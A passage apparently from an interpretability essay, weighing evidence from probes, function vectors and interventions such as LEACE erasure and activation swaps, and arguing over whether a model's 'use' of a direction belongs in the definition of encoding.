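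Nadaf then trained nonlinear probes, along with control probes trained on shuffled answers. The real probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Three of the five failures concern the typical colors of objects. There are so few colors to choose from that the control probes already scored 88 to 99%, which left the real probes little room to do better, so these three failures are uninformative.

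The larger problem is that the comparison involves two different variables. The vector carries an instruction, "name the capital", while the decoders are used to look for the answer, "Paris", in activations that never received the instruction. A linear probe for the task might well succeed. Nadaf's results support this reading, since function vectors worked best in early layers and answers became readable only in late ones. The study is good evidence that steering can succeed even when the decoders fail to find the answer, but not that models use variables that linear probes can't find.

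### What agreement adds, and whether use belongs in the definition

Agreement between a probe and several interventions is stronger evidence than a second successful probe, because the methods fail for different reasons. A dormant pathway can make an addition or a swap succeed, but it can't make LEACE change the output. LEACE can do damage by producing unnatural activations, but a full swap between real inputs avoids this problem. If the model keeps a second copy of the variable elsewhere, erasure may have no effect even if the model uses the direction, but an addition may still work. The most convincing case would fix one vector in advance from the class averages of one data set, then use it for the probe and every intervention on another data set.

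Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use, and the experiments favor keeping the two apart. Whether BERT seems to use phrase ends, for example, depends on whether it can see the word it has to predict. Use relates a direction to a particular output, so if encoding required use, a layer's encodings would change with the task even when its activations stayed the same. The argument for requiring use is that otherwise any by-product with its own direction counts as encoded, perhaps even the XOR of "Alice" and "not", and such by-products don't help explain the model's behavior.

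Whether the model uses the direction matters for changing the model's behavior, but not for monitoring the model. Monitoring requires a readout that transfers to new conditions. Anyone who wants to change behavior needs a direction that affects later layers, and has to specify which behavior they want to change.
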